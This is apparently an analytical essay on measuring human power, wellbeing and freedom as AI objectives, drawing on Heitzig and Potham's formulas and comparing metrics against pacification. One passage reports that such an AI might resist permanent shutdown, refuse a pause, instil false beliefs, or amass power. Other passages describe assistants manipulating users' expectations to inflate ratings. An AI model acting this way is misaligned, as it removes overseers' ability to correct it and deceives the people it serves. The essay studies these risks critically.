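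A measure for a whole city has to account for bystanders and distinguish important options, such as taking a nursing course, from trivial ones, such as choosing a door colour. Heitzig and Potham's proposal tries to do both. It bases its measure of power on the goals a person could attain, and builds that measure in stages.

They start with one person and one possible goal *g*, such as having a dry bedroom. The person's capability C to attain it from state *s* is

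- 1 if the goal already holds in *s*
- 0 if everything has ended without it
- otherwise *γ*ₕ × E[C(*s*′, *g*)], where *s*′ is the next state and E averages over what might happen if the person pursued *g*.

The discount *γ*ₕ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant goals count for less. If it is 0.9, a goal the tenant is sure to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The average depends on how the AI, other people and the tenant behave.

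Individual power adds up these capabilities over all the goals that a person might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^*ζ*

Suppose the tenant can attain any of four goals with certainty (an idealisation, because discounting keeps C below 1 for a goal not yet reached). With *ζ* = 2, the sum is 4 and the tenant has 2 bits. If there are eight goals and the tenant has a 50% chance at each, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and the tenant has 1 bit. With *ζ* = 1, the tenant would have 2 bits in both cases. Heitzig and Potham require *ζ* > 1 so that reliable options count for more than gambles, and they recommend 2.

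*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that high goal-attainment power guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but that a person can have any amount of empowerment and still be unable to attain a single goal. An assistant that maximises empowerment could therefore rank the app that repaints the door above an app with four working buttons.

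They also examine a third quantity, how much an observer could learn about someone's goal from what happens. It fails in a different way. If someone changed the app so that asking for a repair always got the tenant a transfer, and asking for a transfer always got a course, an observer could still infer from the result what the tenant had wanted, although the tenant would never get it. In simulations of random environments, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of them is a safe objective by itself.

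Goal-attainment power again depends on a list, this time of goals instead of options. If the list consisted of 64 door colours, all attainable, the tenant would have 6 bits of power, and opening the nursing course would raise this to only 6.02. With four attainable goals to start with, the same course would add 0.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variants than others. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

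### From one tenant to a city

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ*I)

where the sum runs over everyone. Take *ξ* = 1. Two tenants with 2 bits each give ¼ + ¼ = ½, so P is 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the sum is ⅛ + ½ = ⅝ and P is about 0.68. The average is the same in both cases, but the formula prefers the equal split.

The protection it gives a minority depends on *ξ*. Heitzig and Potham prove that if *k* is at most 2^*ξ* − 1, no gain to *k* people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking another person's last bit. With *ξ* = 1, this protects a tenant against one neighbour, but the gains of two neighbours could outweigh the tenant's loss if each rose from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting one resident against all the others in a city of a million would require a *ξ* of about 20, and P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people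 in the city. The axioms allow any positive *ξ*, so someone has to choose its value.

The long-term objective covers all future moments *u* from the present time *t* onwards:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ *γ*ᵣ^(*u*−*t*) × 2^(−*η*P(*u*)))^*ρ*]

This *η* is unrelated to the one in Empower. It makes L higher when power is steady than when it swings. For example, with *η* and *ρ* set to 1 and the discount *γ*ᵣ ignored, a P of 1 in each of two years gives a sum of ½ + ½ = 1 and an L of 0. A P of 2 in the first year and 0 in the second gives a sum of ¼ + 1 = 1.25 and an L of −0.32.

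Finally, the AI favours actions with a higher L but does not always take the one with the highest. If one action is sure to lead to an L one bit higher than another's, the AI is 2^*β* times as likely to take it, or eight times if *β* is 3. Heitzig and Potham recommend this restraint because Goodhart's problem also arises when human power is the proxy. Their formulas will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised L without limit might damage those aspects.

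| Parameter | Allowed values | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| *γ*ₕ | Between 0 and 1 | Goals that take longer count for more |
| *ζ* | Above 1 | Reliable goals count for more |
| *ξ* | Above 0 | The least powerful people count for more |
| *γ*ᵣ | Between 0 and 1 | People's power in the distant future counts for more |
| *η* | Above 0 | Swings in power over time count against an action more |
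| *ρ* | Above 0 | Uncertainty counts against an action more |
| *β* | Above 0 | The AI pursues L harder |

### How such an AI might behave

Heitzig and Potham work out what the objective would lead to in small models, and one result concerns choice overload. If *b* measures how reliably a person picks the option they want, the best number of options to offer is about (*e*^*b* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), or 6 when *b* and *ζ* are both 2. With those values, a tenant choosing among six flats would pick the one they wanted about 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits of power. With forty flats, the figures would be 16% and 0.02 bits. An AI that maximised empowerment would show all forty. But an AI that pursued Heitzig and Potham's objective would have a reason to show too few if it underestimated how reliably tenants choose.

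The AI would also check before carrying out an order whose effects it couldn't undo. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, it asks for confirmation once. It would make binding promises too, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. In an earlier version of the theory, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the AI assumes that people expect the worst of anything it hasn't ruled out. A promise can then raise, but never lower, people's estimate of their chances of attaining a goal, so the AI has a reason to make promises. A binding promise comes close to Pettit's demand for a rule that the powerful can't change, but it binds the software and not the firm that owns it.

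Other consequences are less welcome. An AI that people rely on has a reason to prevent its permanent shutdown, because people would lose its help. It would usually accept a pause but might refuse one that it expected to seriously harm people. It might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. It could also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it understands. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of these effects are undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when doing so increased human power as the formula measures it. This offers little reassurance if the formula is wrong, and they call for independent teams to try to break the whole approach.

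Dependence on the AI is a subtler problem. The formula counts what people can attain with the AI's help, so the score doesn't fall when a tenant forgets how to complain, as long as the AI can complain for them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it might break down, or turn against people, with some small probability at every step. Teaching the tenant how the complaints procedure works would then raise the score. The amount of teaching would depend on the probability the designers chose.

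### From a five-by-five grid to a city

Heitzig and Potham's AI needs a model of how the world changes, a set of possible goals, and a model of how people would behave if they had each of those goals, but it doesn't need to know what anyone wants. The model of behavior is especially hard to get for goals that few people pursue. If almost no tenants in a city apply to train as nurses, the records contain little about how an application would go. Heitzig and Potham also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model. If the model wrongly predicted that tenants could easily get a transfer, the AI would have no reason to help them get one.

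The size of the calculation is another obstacle. Three agents on a grid of 25 squares can be arranged in at most 15,625 ways, and boxes and goals add more possible states. A city that recorded one yes-or-no fact about each of a million adults would have 2^1,000,000 possible states. Exact methods work backwards through every state, so a city would need approximations. The 2025 paper describes some, but the newer one is purely theoretical and leaves large-scale tests to a follow-up.

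The experiments with real people are also small. Lunar Lander and the coding study had 38 participants in total, and each person used the assistants for a short session on a task with a clear goal. The software had a full list of the actions they could take. Nobody has tested whether an assistant trained this way leaves people with more options a year later, or what happens when thousands of people compete for the same repair slots.

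A city could use part of this work without training an AI on it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower limit on people's influence from two figures in a service's records: how often people who pursue a goal reach it, and how often they would reach it by chance. If 60% of tenants who ask for a transfer get one within a year, and only 2% of those who asked for something else are moved anyway, then asking works. The city would also have to track how many tenants ask, because an assistant that talked most of them out of applying could leave the 60% rate unchanged.

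## Which measures resist pacification

Every measure of wellbeing or freedom has some weakness. One way to compare the measures is to see how each responds to the same six changes.

People give an instant rating at the end of a conversation. They give a later judgement weeks or months afterwards, when the city asks whether they regret what they did. Judging by unshaped preferences means scoring people's lives by what they wanted before the system influenced them, or would want without it. The capability index here is a questionnaire such as ICECAP-A. The last row is the number of complaints, appeals and exits in the city's records, where fewer counts as better, as it usually does for managers.

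Each column changes only one thing. (E) marks entries supported by some evidence, and (R) marks entries based on reasoning alone.

| Measure | Expectations fall | People are sedated or distracted | An unused option goes | Unhappy people stop answering | Useless options appear | Lives improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal measure | Same | Worse | Worse | Same | Same | Better |
| Instant rating | Better (R) | Better (R) | Same (R) | Better (E) | Same (E) | Better (E) |
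| Life satisfaction | Better (E) | Unclear (R) | Same (R) | Better (R) | Same (R) | Better, may fade (E) |
| Later judgement | Better (R) | Worse once it wears off (R) | Same until needed (R) | Better (R) | Same (R) | Better (R) |
| Unshaped preferences | Same (R) | Worse (R) | Worse if once wanted (R) | Same if taken from records (R) | Same (R) | Better if once wanted (R) |
| Capability index | May look better (R) | Unclear (R) | Same if unnoticed (R) | Better (R) | Same (R) | Usually better (E) |
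| Goal-attainment power | Same (R) | Worse (R) | Worse (R) | Same (R) | Better (R) | Better if on the list (R) |
| Complaints, appeals, exits | Better (E) | Better (R) | Same (R) | Same (R) | Same (R) | Unclear (E) |

### How each entry follows

Suppose the tenant with the damp wall comes to think that damp is normal. An instant rating rises because the tenant now compares the same reply with a lower standard. Life satisfaction can rise too, since Oswald and Powdthavee found partial adaptation among disabled people, though other researchers dispute it. The judgement made three months later improves because a tenant who still thinks damp is normal has nothing to regret. The capability index may improve because people decide for themselves what counts as being "able" to do something. Exits fall because satisfied people are less likely to leave homes and jobs, as Kaiser and Oswald found. The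 measure based on the tenant's old preferences doesn't change, because those preferences still favour a dry wall. Goal-attainment power doesn't change either, because it doesn't depend on what the tenant currently wants.

If the assistant instead keeps the tenant amused every evening, or a doctor sedates them, the instant rating probably rises with their mood. Life satisfaction could go either way, because a cheerful evening needn't change someone's view of their whole life. The effect on the capability index is also unclear, because a distracted person may not notice what they can no longer do. Regret comes only if the effect wears off. Judged by unshaped preferences, the treatment is a loss, because most people would have rejected it beforehand. Goal-attainment power falls, because Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version counts the goals people can reach with the information and mental abilities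 they have. But it falls only if the AI's model of the tenant includes the sedation. Complaints fall, because drowsy or amused people make fewer.

When the city closes a transfer list that nobody is using, people don't notice, so instant ratings, life satisfaction and the capability index don't change. Neither does the number of exits, since nobody was leaving that way. Regret appears only when someone needs the list. Unshaped preferences show a loss for any tenant who once hoped to move. If a tenant had four attainable goals and now has three, goal-attainment power drops immediately from 2 bits to 1.58.

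Satisfied users were more likely to reply to the Google surveys, which suggests that instant ratings improve when unhappy people stop answering. The same is true of life satisfaction, later judgements and the capability index, which all come from surveys. Unshaped preferences are unaffected if the city recorded what people wanted at the start and can check its own records for what they got. Survey non-response doesn't affect goal-attainment power, which comes from a model, or complaints, which come from records, but complaint figures would also improve if people gave up on complaining.

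Adding 64 door colours to the tenant's four attainable goals raises goal-attainment power from 2 bits to 6.09. The other measures in the table shouldn't change much. Choice overload might lower instant ratings, but its average effect in experiments is near zero. The colours don't affect how the tenant judges their life, satisfy an earlier wish, or cause regret or complaints, and they fall outside the five areas of the capability index.

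Real improvement is the one change that should improve the score on every measure. In Beijing, the official satisfaction and resolution rates rose together. Life satisfaction rises but may drift back, as it did after marriage in West Germany. Later judgements should improve because people are glad that a problem was repaired. A measure based on unshaped preferences doesn't count a good the person had never wanted, such as a newly discovered love of opera. The capability index was higher for healthy people than for people with depression, though it didn't vary with the quality of local housing. Goal-attainment power rises if the improvement is on the list of goals. Complaints are ambiguous, since solving one Beijing resident's problem encouraged others to call.

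Only 8 of the 42 entries have any evidence behind them, and no measure matches the ideal. Unshaped preferences and goal-attainment power come closest because neither depends on how people feel now. But the first needs a model of what the tenant would have wanted, and the second needs a model of what would happen if the tenant tried. Whoever builds these models can get them wrong or manipulate them. It therefore seems wise to combine measures with different weaknesses. For example, a choice of door colours raises goal-attainment power but not the capability index, and lower expectations reduce complaints but don't change a damp reading.

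### Free and miserable

A person can also have plenty of options and a bad life. Suppose the city repairs the wall, reopens the transfer list and pays for the nursing course. The tenant can now attain 64 goals, which gives 6 bits of power, but works nights, cares for a sick parent and hasn't seen a friend in months. Loneliness lowers the score only if company is one of the listed goals, and even then, losing that one goal lowers the score only from 6 bits to 5.98.

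Overwork is even harder to detect because the formula considers each goal separately. If the tenant has one free evening a week and could spend it on a choir, a course or football, all three count as attainable, although the tenant has time for only one.

The capability index does better because attachment and enjoyment are two of its five areas. But someone with no love or friendship and full marks elsewhere would still score about 0.78. A city that aimed only at freedom could easily neglect such people, which is a good reason to keep wellbeing in the target.

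### Weights, products and floors

Suppose a city must choose one of three policies and has scored each for wellbeing and freedom.

| Policy | Wellbeing | Freedom | Wellbeing + half of freedom | Freedom at least 2? | Wellbeing × freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8.5 | No | 8 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 8.0 | Yes | 14 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | Yes | 18 |

Maximising wellbeing plus half the freedom score selects policy A. Requiring a freedom score of at least 2 and then maximising wellbeing selects B. Multiplying the two scores selects C. The scores are the same in each case, so the choice of policy depends on how they are combined.

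No weight makes B the sole winner. If a point of freedom is worth less than a point of wellbeing, A wins, and if it is worth more, C wins. At equal weights, all three tie at 9. A city that wants a decent minimum of freedom and then as much wellbeing as possible can't reliably express that preference by adjusting a weight.

Multiplying the two scores penalises a very low score on either one. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a benchmark of AI replies that uses a geometric mean so that strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so it also picks C. But the result depends on where the scale starts. If the city added 10 to every freedom score, the products would be 88, 84 and 78, and A would win. A floor is easier to adjust, because it would just move from 2 to 12.

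Some designs use both weights and limits. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) scores each possible reply as

autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × support

and picks the highest-scoring reply whose estimated risk is below a limit that varies with how vulnerable the user seems. Suppose a soothing reply about the damp gets 0.3 for autonomy, 0.4 for dependency, 0 for coercion and 0.9 for support. Its total is 0.215. A reply that explains how to complain, with 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0.5, gets 0.875. The low weight on support keeps warmth from winning by itself. The limit is only as good as the risk estimate, though, which comes from another trained model.

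### Who sets the floor

A floor on freedom has to apply to each person, not to the average. If 90 tenants have a freedom of 2.2 and 10 have 0.2, the average is exactly 2, which meets a floor of 2 even though 10 tenants are far below it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI assistants in high-stakes settings, good average performance shouldn't make up for severe failures of autonomy or consent.

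Policy B only just meets the freedom floor, and a system that maximises wellbeing above a floor will tend to choose policies like it. If the system searches thousands of policies, the survey will overstate freedom for many of those it finds near the floor. Goodhart's law therefore applies to limits as well as targets. The city could set the floor somewhat higher than it needs, and have someone with no stake in the result measure freedom.

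The firm that runs the assistant shouldn't set the floor, because a lower one gives it more room to earn high ratings. The city has a better claim but also a conflict of interest, since it saves money when tenants stop applying for transfers. That leaves the tenants, or a body that answers to them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial precedent, in which about 1,000 demographically representative people helped draft principles for an Anthropic model. The trained model showed less social bias and did as well on benchmarks, but the company was free to ignore the participants' advice.

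Tenants might agree more easily on a short list of rights than on a number. The list might give every tenant the right to report a repair without the assistant, appeal to a human, apply to move, and stop using the assistant without losing their place in any queue.

People don't have to exercise these rights, but whether they may waive them is a harder question. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. But people sometimes have good reasons to bind themselves. A gambler who asks a casino to refuse him entry gives up an option to keep control of his life.

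If a tenant asks to waive the right to move after five years with an assistant that profits from contentment, the request is weak evidence of what they would otherwise want. A sensible rule would let people waive most protections for a limited time, after talking to someone outside the firm, and would not reward the firm for the waiver. Waivers can also affect other tenants. If 900 of 1,000 tenants give up the transfer list, the city may decide the list isn't worth running for the other 100.

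### Scores the system never trains on

One safeguard is to keep some measures out of training. The assistant might learn from user ratings while an independent body surveys life satisfaction, freedom and regret, and never passes individual answers to the firm that trains the assistant. If ratings rise and the survey scores don't, the firm has probably trained its assistant to please users.

The safeguard weakens if the firm uses the independent scores to choose between assistants. Suppose it tests twenty equally good assistants with a survey whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The top scorer will look about 0.19 points better than average through luck alone. A fresh survey would expose that luck, but it wouldn't expose an assistant that scored highest by lowering its users' expectations more than the others did, because those users would sincerely report high satisfaction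 again.

An independent survey also has to reach people who don't reply, and the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz worked out a method for this in 1946. Suppose the city writes to 1,000 tenants, and the 300 who reply average 7 for life satisfaction. Interviewers then choose 100 of the other 700 at random and keep visiting until they get answers, which average 5. The best estimate for all the tenants is (300 × 7 + 700 × 5) / 1,000 = 5.6. The visits are expensive, interviewers would have to trace people who had moved away, and the method doesn't correct for adaptation.

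Records can help with that, but Ruan and colleagues point out that greater use of support services can mean either that conditions have got worse or that more people can get help.

### Taking the assistant away

Ruan and colleagues say that few chatbot studies include a group that abstains. The two-week AI abstention experiment is an exception. A city could run a similar experiment by withdrawing its assistant from randomly chosen tenants for a few months and giving them a human phone line instead.

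Comparing users only with people who have just lost the assistant could badly mislead the city, because dependence would look like benefit. Suppose 60% of current users with damp get it repaired within three months, compared with 35% of those who have lost the assistant. The city might credit the assistant with a gain of 25 percentage points. But if 50% of similar tenants who never had the assistant get a repair, the assistant raises the repair rate by only 10 points while people have it, and the rate for those who lose it is 15 points lower than if they had never used it. To get this third group, the city would need to introduce the assistant gradually and in random order, so it has to plan the trial before launch.

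The trial also lets people judge the assistant after time away from it. The best time to ask whether they want it back is at the end of the break, because on the first day their answers may reflect habit more than considered judgment. Even then, the assistant may still influence their answers, since months without it may not undo the effects of years of use.

### Asking people how they want to change

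People have views about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call these meta-preferences. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed his taste would benefit him. Someone else might enjoy a film and wish they didn't.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should ask before it changes someone's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers beforehand. It could also show people the tastes it has inferred, so they can say whether they want to keep them. A housing assistant could ask each new tenant whether they would want help pushing for a slow repair, help minding the delay less, or both. The answers would show which tenants want Stoic exercises and which want a builder. Asking would also avoid the penalty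 that a limit on all preference shifts imposes on the opera lover.

Meta-preferences are probably more stable than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change them too and then appear to have consent. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the deeper objection that correcting preferences for bias or manipulation requires someone to decide what counts as full information or a distorting influence, and preferences alone can't settle that. The same objection applies to the row for unshaped preferences in the comparison table, because choosing which influences to subtract is a value judgement.

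Kanwal and Tran turn several such judgements into limits on what an AI may do while it tries to improve someone's life:

- It shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- The person should endorse the result when they look back.
- Their preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor.
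- Factual errors behind their preferences shouldn't grow.
- When the AI is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The third limit caps the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline, both at every moment and in total over time. If the total allowed over a year is 1.0, an assistant that shifts the tenant's preferences by 0.1 in January and keeps them there reaches 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 and breaks the limit, even though the shift is small.

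The second limit does little against pacification because Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the preferences the person has at the end, and the contented tenant would endorse everything. The fourth limit is more useful because an assistant would break it by leaving the tenant increasingly convinced that the landlord had no duty to fix damp, even if the assistant never lied. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or the size of each limit, but they note that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

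One precaution is to ask tenants on the first day what they want from the assistant and store their answers outside the firm. Tenants could revise these answers, preferably in a conversation without the assistant.

### IEEE 7010

In 2020 IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 7010, a standard for measuring AI's effects on wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, describe its five activities in *IEEE 7010*. An organisation works out whom its system may affect and talks to them, picks wellbeing indicators, collects data, uses the results to improve the system, then repeats the process. The indicators come from twelve domains, of which satisfaction with life is only one, alongside others such as work, health, community and government. The organisation should collect data before people use the system and compare users with a similar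 population.

This would catch some of the failures in the comparison table, since a rise in satisfaction would be reported alongside figures on housing and work. The strongest objection is that the standard is voluntary and leaves most decisions to the organisation it is meant to check. A firm could choose flattering indicators, find that tenants had stopped applying for transfers, and change nothing. Schiff and colleagues also acknowledge that changes in wellbeing are hard to attribute to a particular system, though they don't think this justifies giving up on measurement.

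They had no case studies to report at publication. IEEE (2020) lists the standard as active but shows no current projects for its working group. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* now aims to extend it with practical guides, indicators and proposals for future standards.

### The 2026 proposals

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every provider of language models to offer at least one mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Users could overrule the assistant at any time. Developers would train it partly on delayed outcomes, such as progress towards a goal or less regret.

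They describe three kinds of training signal, from least to most expensive. Developers could score single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, or compare whole conversations by what people say about them later. Developers would first use follow-up surveys for evaluation and, once the surveys were validated, perhaps for training.

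The strongest objection to that last step is that the follow-up survey stops being an independent check as soon as developers train on it. An assistant rewarded for low regret could reduce regret by helping people choose well or by keeping them from learning what they had missed. Anderson and colleagues deal mainly with other objections, including privacy, biased follow-ups and paternalism. They answer that surveys should be optional and minimal, and that today's alternative is to optimise for engagement, which nobody audits for long-term effects. They are right about the alternative, but a provider that adopted their proposal would still need a second survey that it never trained on.

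*Positive Alignment*, a paper whose writers include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should support human and ecological flourishing as well as avoid harm. It proposes tracking autonomy, skill and resilience alongside mood. It also suggests testing whether an assistant helps someone both finish a task and learn to do it alone, which a pacifying assistant would fail to do.

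Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge the problem of who decides what flourishing is, and they distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that others impose on them. They would let users and communities set their own aims, under many centres of oversight instead of one. This is a good safeguard against a company imposing its own idea of the good life, but a weaker one against pacification, because an assistant that has already influenced a user can influence the aims that the user sets for it.

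Ruan and colleagues propose a "Return on Flourishing", the change in a weighted flourishing score divided by the resources spent. Dividing by cost is risky if persuasion can raise the score. Suppose £10 of soothing conversation raises the tenant's score by 0.1, and a £2,000 repair raises it by 1. The conversation looks twenty times better, returning 0.01 points per pound against 0.0005 for the repair. They do combine surveys with records of housing, health and work, and add safeguards against unacceptable losses in any one area. They also say the measure isn't ready to serve as an AI's reward, and its weights still need testing and public agreement.
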